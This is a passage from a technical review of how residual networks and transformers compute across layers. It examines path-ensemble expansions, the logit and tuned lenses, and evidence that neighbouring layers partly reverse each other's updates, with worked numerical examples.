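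The second-order term also differs from the path in the diagram. Running 1 through both blocks in a chain gives F(F(1)) = 1, whereas the theorem has F'(1)F(1) = 2. Dherin and Munn note this difference and add that the higher orders are much harder to interpret because they involve all the higher derivatives. They present the theorem as a proof that adding depth is equivalent to enlarging an ensemble, while granting that the analogy is inexact because the paths share parameters. The theorem establishes what the low-order terms are, but not that they dominate in a trained network, and Dherin and Munn did not measure the remainder.

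Their experiments concern a different consequence. The number of terms grows exponentially with depth, so without normalisation the output should explode unless λ is small. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and obtained these test accuracies, in percent:

| Scaling of the updates | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, batch normalisation | 90.0 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| λ = 1, no normalisation | 85.2 | failed | failed |
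| λ = 1/n, no normalisation | 87.9 | 87.5 | 81.5 |
| λ = 1/√n, no normalisation | 88.0 | 89.0 | 86.8 |

Small updates make very deep networks trainable, as predicted, but the comparison between the last two rows gives less support to the idea that short paths matter most. There are roughly n^k/k! terms of order k. With λ = 1/n, their combined weight is about 1/k!, which shrinks quickly as k grows, so short terms dominate. With λ = 1/√n, it is about n^(k/2)/k!, which for 100 blocks rises from 10 at the first order to 50 at the second and keeps rising until about the tenth. These figures assume that all terms are equally large and do not cancel. The networks that gave longer terms more weight were more accurate, and Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n may suppress the higher orders too much.

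### How strongly blocks interact

If paths depend little on one another and the short ones dominate, the network's output should be close to a sum of contributions from single blocks and small groups of blocks. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do ResNets Route?* by switching blocks on and off in every possible combination. This was feasible because they used two small ResNets trained on ImageNet. ResNet-18 has 8 blocks and 256 combinations, and ResNet-34 has 16 blocks and 65,536.

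They define the interaction of a group of blocks as what the group adds beyond the contributions of all its smaller subgroups. In the example with z² and λ = 1, the output is 1 with both blocks off, 2 with either one on, and 6 with both on. Each block alone contributes 1. Their interaction is

6 - 2 - 2 + 1 = 3

and 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6 recovers the full output. This works for any number of blocks and leaves no remainder. The 3 consists of the second-order term of the theorem, 2, and its remainder, 1.

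Averaging the outputs of all the partial networks, as one would with an ensemble, did not reproduce the full network's predictions. On ResNet-18, the average picked the same category for 0.6% of images. The interactions were also far from low-order, with their squared size peaking at groups of 5 blocks in ResNet-18 and 10 in ResNet-34. Shrinking the updates moved the peak towards smaller groups but also substantially changed the predictions.

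This is a serious problem for the claim that paths are nearly independent, though the peaks are weaker evidence than they look. Computing the interaction of k blocks means adding and subtracting the outputs of 2^k partial networks, and there are C(n, k) groups of k blocks in a network of n. If those outputs were unrelated random numbers, the total squared size at order k would be proportional to C(n, k) × 2^k. That product is largest at orders 5 and 6 for 8 blocks and at order 11 for 16 blocks, close to what Yan and colleagues found. Much of the high-order interaction may therefore come from the erratic outputs of networks that have lost most of their blocks. These two ResNets are also much shallower than the 54-block network and probably have less redundancy.

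### Jet expansions of language models

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) split transformers into paths and measured part of what was left over in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*. They used *jets*, which are Taylor expansions cut off after a chosen order and treated as functions. For example, the first-order jet of f around a base point x1 is f(x1) + f'(x1)(x - x1).

The obstacle is still that a nonlinear block receives a sum. If its input is x1 + x2, Chen and colleagues expand the block once around x1 and once around x2, evaluate both expansions at the full sum, and take a weighted average with weights that add up to one. Each expansion belongs to one part of the input. In a two-block network, this splits the second block's update into a part for the original input and a part for the first block's update. The readout therefore receives four pieces, and expanding the readout in the same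 way gives four paths from input to output. Applying the procedure at every block yields 2^n paths for n blocks, plus a remainder defined as whatever the paths miss.

In the example with z² and λ = 1, the second block receives 1 + 1 and outputs 4. Zeroth-order expansions evaluate the block at each part. Both equal 1, so their average is 1 and the remainder is 3. First-order expansions give 1 + 2(2 - 1) = 3, leaving a remainder of 1. At second order the remainder is zero, because all higher derivatives of z² are zero. Chen and colleagues warn that, in general, the remainder need not vanish as the order increases.

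The split can be exact for two kinds of network. In a linear residual network, the 2^n paths are separate functions that add up to the output. A network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU has an exact first-order expansion, but only if the weights used to combine the expansions around each part depend on the input. For example, if the parts are 1 and -2, the ReLU of their sum is 0. The expansion around 1 gives 1 + (-2) = -1 and the one around -2 gives 0, so the expansion around -2 must get all the weight. If the parts are 2 and -1, the ReLU of their sum is 1, and the expansion around 2 must get all the weight. Choosing the weights requires knowing the sign of the whole sum, so the paths do not operate independently even in this kind of network.

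How much of a real model's output the paths miss depends on which paths Chen and colleagues extract. Some of their expansions split only the readout, either around the stream after one layer (at order zero this is the logit lens) or around the separate updates of all the blocks. They compared the resulting logits with the model's own on 100 sentences, using GPT-2, GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-2.7B. The average cosine similarity was mostly between 0.85 and 1. At a cosine of 0.85, even the best rescaling of the paths' logits still leaves an error 53% as long as the model's logit vector, since √(1 - 0.85²) ≈ 0.53. At 0.993, the value for one of their example sentences, the error is 12% as long.

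These small remainders do not support the view of the network as an exponential collection of paths. An expansion around the separate updates has about one term per block, which is the linear count of Wu and colleagues, and each update still depends on all the layers before it. Chen and colleagues present the full set of 2^n paths as a theoretical upper limit, and their similarity figures do not apply to it.

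They did extract some truly short paths, such as the one from a token's embedding through a single MLP to the output. This path depends only on the current token, so they could evaluate it for the entire vocabulary and tabulate which next tokens it favours. In Llama-2-7B, the path through MLP 6 favours the ending "-ing", and removing that MLP lowered the ending's score by 14.61. The remainder is large for these paths, as they expected, because the model's output depends on far more than the current token. Removing MLP 6 also cuts every other path through it, so the result confirms that the MLP promotes "-ing" but doesn't show that the short path alone is responsible.

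Lesions are a special case of the same method. Chen and colleagues show that deleting a block amounts to a zeroth-order expansion around the state before it, so the size of the remainder measures the damage. The remainder is small for most single blocks in the 110-layer ResNet, and it varies with the layer in transformers, where later studies made the same kind of lesion. A small remainder means that the rest of the network responds almost as it did before, which could be because the block's update was small, because later blocks corrected the error, or because the network had other paths to the same answer.

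## Do a transformer's middle layers already hold an estimate of its output?

Because a transformer is one long stage, the iterative estimation view should apply from its first layer to its last, if it applies at all. A strict version of the view fails because, as Gurnee and colleagues note, the stream starts out encoding little more than the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one. At the word "Abraham", for example, the stream first represents "Abraham" and must end up giving "Lincoln" a high score. The layers must replace some of the old content, or at least move it out of the directions that the output matrix uses.

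The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and used it to look for this change in GPT-2. The input token seemed to vanish after the first layer, though nostalgebraist had expected a gradual switch from early layers that looked like the input to late layers that looked like the output. After the first layer, the lens returned nonsense or simple guesses, often of the right part of speech, and by the middle of the network it returned a "pretty good guess". For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", it returned "oreceptor" and then, in later layers, "oregressive".

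The sudden disappearance was partly an effect of the measure. nostalgebraist had compared each layer with the output using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and gives different results depending on which one it starts from. When the comparison started from the input, the jump was far smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands among 50,257 tokens, and the rare word "plasma", which the model had to copy later in the text, stayed especially prominent. GPT-2 therefore keeps some information about the input while it builds the prediction.

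### Three possible targets

Middle layers could hold an estimate of the final hidden state, the next-token distribution, or the features. If they held an estimate of the final hidden state, the residual stream would already be close to its final value and its errors would average out, which requires the remaining updates to average zero. This is the closest equivalent to the condition that Greff and colleagues set for ResNets.

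The stream can hold an estimate of the next-token distribution while looking quite different from its final value, as long as one can recover the prediction from it. nostalgebraist points out that a model could rotate the stream at every layer without changing its outputs, and the logit lens would then return nonsense. In real models, skip connections discourage this by making it easy to keep the same directions, as does the usual penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. If the penalty grows with the square of a change, ten changes of size 0.1 together incur a tenth of the penalty of one change of size 1.

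An unbiased estimate of the final state can still give a biased distribution. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and a single number z in the stream gives the first one a probability of 1/(1 + e^(-z)). In five contexts, the final z is -1 four times and 4 once, which averages 0. An early layer with z = 0 in all five contexts is therefore an unbiased estimate of the final z. But it gives the first token a probability of 50%, while the final probabilities average 41%.

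Whether a feature keeps its meaning across layers is also a separate question from whether those layers hold an estimate of the output. A direction that represents French text at layer 10 might still do so at layer 20 but carry little information about the next token.

### Bias in the logit lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tested whether the logit lens gives an unbiased estimate of the next-token distribution. For each token v, they averaged the probability that the lens gives it at layer ℓ over all positions in a large sample of text. Call this average q_ℓ(v), and call the same average for the model's final output p(v). The lens is unbiased if

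q_ℓ(v) = p(v) for every token v

and its bias is the KL divergence between the two averages:

bias = Σ p(v) log₂(p(v) / q_ℓ(v))

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the result is in bits.

Belrose and colleagues justify the condition with a betting argument. If the lens always gives "the" too little probability at layer 10, we can predict that later layers will raise it. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction, because the agent could have made the change already. Anyone who knew the direction could also win money by betting against the agent.

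For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens gives the tokens that the model typically predicts about one-sixteenth of the average probability they should have (2⁴ = 16). By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits, or a factor of 1.005.

GPT-Neo is a difficult case for the lens, which works much better on GPT-2. But the lens failed on GPT-Neo even though Belrose and colleagues had made the test easier by running the model's last layer before the readout. It also failed on BLOOM and OPT 125M, where it often returned the input token as its top prediction in more than half of the layers.

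The raw stream in GPT-Neo is therefore not an unbiased estimate of the output distribution. Finding no bias would have been less informative, because a lens that ignored the text and always returned the average distribution p would also be unbiased.

### Representational drift and the tuned lens

The bias may arise because the logit lens skips the remaining layers, which amounts to setting their updates to zero. If those updates have a non-zero average, the output step receives a vector unlike those it normally gets. Adding a constant vector would correct this.

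Another cause is *representational drift*, in which the model represents the same feature differently at different depths. Belrose and colleagues looked for drift in the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much each direction varies and which directions vary together. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with extremely high variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the matrix. With these removed, the matrices of two layers become steadily less similar as the layers get farther apart. The covariance often changes sharply at the final layer, so an output matrix made for that layer may decode earlier layers incorrectly.

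The *tuned lens* corrects for both problems by applying a learned matrix and a learned constant before the logit lens:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

Belrose and colleagues call the pair (A_ℓ, b_ℓ) the *translator* for layer ℓ. They freeze the model's weights and train each translator to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. Before training, A_ℓ is the identity and b_ℓ is zero, so the tuned lens starts out as the logit lens.

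The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, but its training nearly guarantees that. If a translator could adjust the score of every vocabulary token separately, the best fit would match the model's average output probabilities exactly. Real translators have fewer free parameters, but training still pushes them toward that match.

Perplexity also fell from layer to layer in models with up to 20 billion parameters, which shows that predictive information becomes easier to read with depth. But the layers may not be refining a prediction, since a network that detected edges, then parts, then faces would also support better classifiers at each successive layer.

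Training a translator on one layer and using it on another is a more informative test. If all layers updated one estimate in one format, a single translator should work on all of them. In Pythia 12B, translators usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest increase in loss. The increase was larger for layers whose covariance matrices were less alike (rank correlation -0.78). Layers evidently share most of their format with their neighbours and less with distant layers. This is consistent with either a slowly improving estimate or a slow replacement of old features by new ones.

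### Does the translator do the estimating?

A translator's matrix can learn new associations as well as undo a rotation. If layer 3 contains only the information that the current word is "Abraham", the translator can learn to turn this into a high score for "Lincoln". The result will look like a prediction even if the model itself only makes this association ten layers later.

The training target partly answers this objection. Belrose and colleagues trained the translators on the model's own output rather than the true next tokens, so training doesn't reward a translator for learning anything about language that the model hasn't learned. This keeps the lens from predicting text better than the model does, but a translator could still compute a prediction at a middle layer that the model itself reaches only in later layers.

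*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often each lens ranked the correct next token first in a 12-layer model, which gives an idea of how much a translator can add.

| State read | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| After layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| After layer 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| After layer 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| After layer 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| After layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

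No layer has run yet at the embedding, so the extra accuracy there must come from the translator. The translator adds the most accuracy after layer 7, where it contributes 8.2 percentage points. In the last few layers, the logit lens recovers most of the correct tokens without a translator.

The gap is much wider in newer models. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and counted how often each type of lens ranked the model's eventual choice first. Over the long middle part of the network, the tuned lens reached about 56%, while the logit lens stayed between 3% and 10%. The logit lens rose to between 30% and 50% only in roughly the last fifth of the layers, where the updates were also up to ten times as long as earlier ones.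 So the middle layers of these models do not hold anything close to the final hidden state.

It is harder to say whether the middle layers hold the prediction in another form. Lombardo and colleagues think they do, in directions that overlap with those of other features, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A translator that assembles the prediction from separate clues would produce the same percentages.

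In one of two causal tests, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the stream whose removal changes the lens's output most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed a direction by fixing the stream's value along it at the average. They then removed the same directions from the running model's stream and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model.

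In the other test, Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens's output and the model's change in the same way. They replaced the stream's content along the ten most influential directions at a layer with content from a different text. In Pythia 160M, the resulting shift in the lens's probabilities resembled the shift in the model's, more so at later layers. The resemblance was somewhat closer for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

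These results make it unlikely that the translators rely on features the model doesn't use, but they don't show that the prediction already exists at the layer where the lens is applied. Removing the information that the current word is "Abraham" would lower the score of "Lincoln" in both the lens and the model, whether the model has already derived "Lincoln" from "Abraham" by that layer or the translator does so itself.

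On two-hop questions, the tuned lens tends to skip the intermediate concept and seems to predict the answer before the model has computed it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relays Gurnee and colleagues' explanation that a lens trained to match the output learns correlations rather than causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the tuned lens is designed to show what a model is likely to predict, not what it is computing.

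Much of what a layer computes may not be a prediction of any token. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes a transformer whose units are easier to interpret than usual. Most of the detectors in its MLPs responded selectively to some kind of input, but only about half of them produced output that decoded to a category of words, even through a tuned lens. Abstract concepts became readable as tokens only in the last layers. Oskin's training method is unusual, so the proportions may differ in ordinary models.

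### Middle layers that do better than the output

The best evidence that the stream itself contains a prediction is that the lens sometimes does better than the model. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave language models sequences generated by a hidden Markov model, a random process whose true next-token probabilities can be calculated. The tuned lens was most accurate at early-to-middle layers, where it came closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output did. Its translators were trained only to imitate that output, so they could not have learned the true probabilities in training. The paper suggests that later layers apply patterns learned from ordinary text that are wrong for these sequences. However, when the final output is overconfident, a readout can also score better by being less confident, so a better prediction might not explain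 the whole gap.

Belrose and colleagues saw a similar reversal with prompts that contained incorrectly labelled examples. In three models, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. The 12-layer model in *Darkness Visible* shows a milder form of this on ordinary text. The tuned lens ranked the correct token first at some layer for 47% of tokens, but the model's final accuracy was 39%. So for at least 8% of tokens, a later layer replaced a correct top token with a wrong one. Some of those earlier correct tokens were probably luck, because a top token that changes often has more chances to be right.

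In these cases, the middle layers held a better estimate of the right answer than the output did. This is hard to reconcile with the iterative inference view, on which each layer should lower the loss, but it is compatible with a theory on which the layers merely converge towards the model's own output.

### Completing idioms

Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, tracked predictions through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. They gave the model 330 English idioms to complete, each missing its last word. At each layer, they applied the logit lens and computed the loss on the correct word. The median loss fell at almost every layer, including for idioms that the model completed wrongly.

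The top token did not improve as smoothly as the loss. For "every cloud has a silver", it was "fish" from layer 6 to layer 22 and "lining" after that. For "pie in the", it changed from "midst" to "pudding", "mouth" and "pie" before becoming "sky" at layer 38. "Fish" is a reasonable continuation of "silver" alone, just as "oreceptor" is of "aut". The early predictions seem to depend mostly on the last word, and the later ones on the whole phrase. They could be successive estimates of the same thing, but each uses more evidence than the last. An ordinary iterative method, by contrast, starts with all the evidence and only needs more rounds of calculation.

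Brothers and colleagues also argue that the speed and degree of convergence show how uncertain the model is. Their main figure does not test the claim about speed. They scored each completion by the negative logarithm of the probability that the final layer gave the chosen word. A randomly picked correct completion has a lower score than a randomly picked incorrect one 92% of the time. But this score measures only the model's confidence in its answer, and it would be the same however the intermediate layers had arrived at that probability.

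Belrose and colleagues provide better evidence that the path through the layers matters. They defined the *prediction depth* of an example as the number of layers after which the tuned lens's top answer stops changing. They then used checkpoints saved during Pythia 12B's training to find when the model had settled on its answer for each example. Examples that took longer to learn tended to have a greater prediction depth. The rank correlation was positive on all eleven tasks they list, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens in place of the tuned lens, it was negative on two.

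### Early guesses that the model later overturns

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe how a model reaches its prediction as guessing and then refining. They applied tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B as the models continued passages from Wikipedia. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the lens's top token was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75% of cases, though these ten made up only about a third of the model's final predictions. Across the models, later layers changed roughly 60 to 80% of the early guesses, including almost all of those that were rare tokens.

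A guess can be a good estimate even if it is usually wrong. Suppose that, given the little information available at layer 1, "the" has a 20% chance of coming next and no other token has a higher one. Then "the" is the best guess and 20% is the right probability, even though the guess will be wrong about 80% of the time. So a high rate of overturned guesses does not count against the estimation view. But a fixed guess of "the", which contains no information about the text, would be overturned just as often.

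The common tokens could also come from the lens rather than the model. When a translator can't extract anything useful from the residual stream, it does best by returning the average distribution, in which the top token is a common one. With the logit lens, the top tokens in early layers were mostly rare, although Gupta and colleagues reasonably consider that lens unreliable there.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" defends the lens by reporting that its average probability for each token matched that of the final output, but training nearly guarantees this match. The paper also argues that a flawed lens would produce common tokens at every layer, whereas they dominate only the early ones. But a translator would fall back on common tokens only where the residual stream contains little information about the output, so one would expect this pattern whether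 or not the lens is flawed.

In a third, stronger check, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, which greatly weakened the incentive for the translators to predict it. "The" remained the second most frequent top token in early layers. The early stream may therefore really be biased towards common words, though the translators could also have learned to promote "the" indirectly, through other words that the model treats similarly.

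Gupta and colleagues found that easy tokens reach the top of the lens's ranking in earlier layers. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, words such as "the" and "a" first ranked top around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. Part of this difference is coincidence. If the lens returns "the" by default, its early predictions will be correct whenever the answer is "the".

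Their results on facts are harder to explain this way. For answers of three tokens, the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. For example, once the model has produced "New York", it needs little further computation to predict "City".

The most important question for the theory is whether later layers use the early guess. Gupta and colleagues tested this without a lens. They had Pythia-6.9B label a text as positive or negative, and recorded the stream at the position where it was about to answer. They then inserted this stream at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they inserted the stream in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in later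 ones.

The early state at that position was evidently dispensable. Later layers could gather what they needed from the other positions, so whatever guess the early state contained was not a draft that they had to correct. (The experiment counted only whether the answer was one of the letters, so the insertion may still have changed which letter the model chose.)

The state in the later layers determined what kind of answer the model gave. According to the tuned lens, the valid options had reached the top of the ranking by about the middle of the network, and the remaining layers selected one of them. In Pythia-6.9B and two of the other three models, the depth at which the options reached the top matched the depth at which the inserted stream began to control the output. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed this change too late, partly because "neutral", which was not one of the options, ranked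 near the top. For this kind of question, the middle layers seem to hold an estimate that the later layers refine, but that estimate only narrows the answer to a few options.

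## Does each transformer layer improve on the last?

Researchers can compare a layer's update with the gradient of the loss to see whether the update improves the prediction, and with the previous layer's update to see whether it continues or undoes that layer's work. The competing views imply different results for both comparisons.

On the iterative inference view, every update should have a negative cosine with the gradient. On the ensemble view, blocks depend little on one another, so changing one layer's update should barely affect the next one's. On the simplest version of the representation view, each layer writes new features into unused directions, so neighbouring updates are at right angles. Layers may also delete features that are no longer needed, but there is no obvious reason for them to mainly delete what the previous layer wrote.

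The iterative estimation view allows neighbouring updates to agree or to conflict. Suppose, as in the derivation of the highway layer, that a layer mixes an old estimate with error variance σ1² and an independent new one with error variance σ2², giving the new one a weight of T. The next layer does the same with another independent estimate and a weight of T'. The covariance of the two updates is then

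-T T' (Tσ2² - (1 - T)σ1²)

This is zero when T has its best value, which is 0.8 if the variances are 4 and 1. If a layer gives its new estimate more weight than that, it changes the state too much, and the next layer tends to reverse part of the change. With less weight, the change is too small, and the next layer tends to continue in the same direction. Opposing updates are therefore compatible with layers that estimate the same thing but overcorrect.

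### Updates and the gradient

An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* repeats Jastrzębski and colleagues' ResNet measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers. Belrose and colleagues treated the residual streams at all positions of a text as one vector with 8,388,608 dimensions (4,096 at each of 2,048 positions). For each layer, they computed the cosine between the layer's update to this vector and the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector, using a sample of about 16 million tokens.

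At every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, so at most 0.25% of an update's squared length lay along the gradient. Belrose and colleagues also drew 250 random vectors of the same dimension and computed the cosines between them. Only 5% of these cosines fell below -0.0006, while nearly all of the model's did.

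Random vectors are a weak baseline, because real updates and gradients both tend to point in certain directions. A stricter comparison would pair the update from one text with the gradient from another. If those cosines were also negative, the layers might only be making a general adjustment, such as raising the scores of common words. The cosines' consistent sign is better evidence than their size, since unrelated vectors would have a negative cosine only half the time.

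However, the consistency comes partly from summing 2,048 contributions to each text's inner product, one from each position. If these were independent and roughly normally distributed, the sum would be negative 95% of the time even if each contribution were negative only about 51% of the time. So the result supports the claim that layers lower the loss on average, but a layer could still make the prediction worse at nearly half of all positions. Brothers and colleagues looked at single predictions in their idiom experiment, but the steady fall they reported was only in the median loss, which also summarizes many predictions.

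As with ResNets, a negative cosine can't show whether a layer refined an old feature or added a useful new one. Comparing neighbouring updates instead shows what happens to a layer's contribution after the layer has written it.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, computed the cosine between the total updates (attention plus MLP) of every pair of layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text from the WikiText dataset. In five of the seven model families they studied (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the updates of neighbouring layers opposed each other. The average cosine for a neighbouring pair was typically between -0.15 and -0.3 and sometimes as low as -0.4. This opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Updates from layers farther apart were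 mostly at right angles or pointed in similar directions.

If two updates are equally long and have a cosine of -0.2, the second cancels 20% of the first. The other 80% stays in the residual stream, at least until later layers act on it. Of the second update's squared length, 96% lies in directions orthogonal to the first. Layers therefore regularly cancel part of each other's updates, but only a modest part.

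Chance can't explain cosines of this size. The cosine between random vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B has a standard deviation of only 0.016. Patrawala and colleagues also made a stricter comparison, pairing one layer's update at one token with the next layer's update at a different token. This takes into account that most of the variation in a layer's updates lies in 500 to 800 dimensions. The standard deviation rose to 0.033, which still puts a cosine of -0.1 three standard deviations below the mean.

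Models learn this behaviour during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition after 5% of training. By 21%, consistent opposition had appeared between some middle layers, and it then grew stronger and spread to more layers. Two OLMo 2 models followed the same pattern. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not show the effect. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this may be because both designs include dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a sublayer's output during training. They did not test Pythia, so the gradient result and the opposing updates come from different models.

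The MLPs do most of the correcting. Their outputs oppose those of the previous layer's MLP and of the attention sublayers before them. Attention outputs also oppose the preceding MLP's output, but they tend to agree with one another. Csordás and colleagues compared each update with the whole stream instead of the previous update, and likewise found that much of the first half of the network tends to erase what is already in the stream. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports a similar comparison across several model families, in which Phi-1 was the main exception to the usual trend.

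The number of corrections varied between tokens. Patrawala and colleagues counted every cosine below -0.1 as a correction and found an average of 12.4 per newline in Llama 3.1 8B, but 7.6 per occurrence of "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation marks tended to have many, and the marker that opens every text had none. The researchers suggest that layers correct each other more on tokens whose meaning depends on context. In support, they found about one more correction per token for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text.

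Some of the token counts are weaker evidence than they seem. "Jul" and "Today" each occurred exactly 100 times and had the same number of corrections every time. They presumably come from a date line at the top of each of the 100 conversations, in which case each token provides only one observation, repeated 100 times.

### Changing one update to see how the next responds

Two layers could oppose each other because both respond to something earlier in the network. To test whether the second layer responds to the first, Patrawala and colleagues changed the first layer's update and watched the second. If x is the stream before the first layer and a is that layer's update, the second layer normally reads x + a. They gave it

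x + (1 + α)a

with α between -1 and 1. At α = -1 the update is missing, at 0 it is normal and at 1 it is doubled.

The cosine between the first layer's update, a, and the second layer's update fell almost linearly as the researchers increased α, the factor by which they scaled a. When they doubled a, the second layer's update opposed it more strongly. When they removed a, the cosine became positive, especially in early layers, which means the second layer wrote some of what the first would have written. When they scaled a to more than about three times its normal size, the second layer's correction began to weaken.

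These results count against a strong form of the ensemble view, since the second layer's contribution depends directly on the first's. They also suggest that a network without independent paths might survive the loss of a layer because the next layer makes up for part of the missing update. But updates are not removed or doubled in normal use, and Patrawala and colleagues acknowledge that the compensation may come from a separate mechanism.

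### Which directions does a layer reverse?

The second layer might shrink the whole of the previous update or reverse only certain parts of it. To find out, Patrawala and colleagues computed the Jacobian J of the second layer's update, so that a small change Δ in the layer's input changes the update by about JΔ. Whether this response opposes the change depends on the sign of Δ · JΔ, and replacing J with its symmetric part

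S = (J + Jᵀ)/2

leaves that number the same. A symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other, and each eigenvalue gives the layer's response along one of them. An eigenvalue of -1 means that the layer cancels whatever arrives in that direction, 0 that it leaves it alone, and 0.5 that it adds half as much again. If a contains 2 units along a direction with eigenvalue -1 and 2 along another with eigenvalue 0.5, the response leaves 0 units of the first and 3 of the second.

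About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. Patrawala and colleagues then looked at the fifty directions that made up the largest part of a, using 50 pairs of layers and tokens with a correction and 50 without. In pairs with a correction, the eigenvalues clustered around -1 and, less strongly, around 0.5. In the other pairs, they clustered around 0. The second layer therefore reverses some parts of the update and strengthens others. (The fifty directions contained a little over 15% of the variance of a, so the measurement doesn't cover most of the update.)

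An eigenvalue of -1 doesn't have to mean that the layer discards information. Suppose a layer rotates a two-dimensional part of the stream by 90 degrees, moving whatever was in the first direction into the second. The update that does this has the Jacobian

J = [-1 -1; 1 -1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its symmetric part has -1 twice on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so both eigenvalues are -1. By this measure the layer has completely reversed its input, yet all the information is still there in new directions. Some of the apparent corrections may be re-encoding of this kind, and the tuned lens results already suggest that models change how they represent features from layer to layer.

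### Proposing and rejecting

Patrawala and colleagues suggest a different interpretation, in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next, which can use more context through attention, removes the ones that don't fit. Their example is the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202". One layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. This would explain why corrections are selective, are more frequent later in a text, and involve attention. The researchers note that they didn't test the hypothesis directly.

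If the iterative estimation hypothesis is correct, a tool that lists the features in a single layer's output will include some that the next layer then deletes. Patrawala and colleagues cite an earlier study of one such tool, in which more than half of the active features had little or nothing to do with the text. That result fits the hypothesis, but it could also occur because the tool finds poor features.

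The follow-up paper *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) tests whether the next layer responds specifically to the previous layer's update. It divides the next layer's output along that update into three parts: what attention writes, what the MLP would write if the update were absent, and how much less the MLP writes because the update is present, which the paper calls damping. If the MLP cancels particular updates, it should damp the previous layer's actual update more than an update from the same layer at another token. In all ten models with gated MLPs, it damped the actual update less.

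In a gated MLP, one part of each neuron multiplies the output of another, much like the gates in a highway layer. SiLU and GELU, the functions that compute the gates, don't go exactly to zero when a gate closes. For example, SiLU is z/(1 + e^(-z)), which is about -0.27 at z = -1. A neuron with a closed gate therefore still writes a little, with the opposite sign from when its gate is open. *Closed Gates Leak* traces the damping to these neurons. Updates from neighbouring layers oppose each other when the damping is larger than what the next layer otherwise writes in the same direction.

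This makes targeted rejection less likely as the main cause but doesn't rule it out. A layer could strongly damp a few features that don't fit and leave the ones that do unchanged, and an average might not show this. But much of the correction seems to be a general shrinking of the stream, which affects whatever the previous layer wrote.

### Could the layers be overshooting?

Reversal doesn't refute refinement, because ordinary gradient descent can reverse itself at every step. Take the loss ½kx², where k is the curvature. Its gradient is kx, so a step of size η gives

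x_new = x - ηkx = (1 - ηk)x

Each update is (1 - ηk) times the one before it. If ηk is below 1, x approaches the minimum from one side and the updates all point the same way. If ηk is between 1 and 2, every step overshoots, so each update points in the opposite direction to the last, but x still converges. With ηk = 1.2 and a start at 1, x goes to -0.2, then 0.04, then -0.008, and the loss falls by 96% at every step. Overshooting can also be selective, because with several dimensions the updates can reverse along directions of high curvature while continuing the same way along directions of low curvature.

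The same example reproduces the intervention on the update. The table shows how removing or doubling the first step, normally -1.2, affects the second.

| First update | State after it | Second update | Patrawala and colleagues, typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| removed | 1 | -1.2 | second layer continues the missing update |
| normal | -0.2 | +0.24 | second layer opposes the first |
| doubled | -1.4 | +1.68 | second layer opposes the first more strongly |

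The second step depends only on how far the state is from the minimum, so it can be computed without separating out the previous step's contribution. That separation would be hard for a transformer layer because the layer receives only the sum of all earlier updates.

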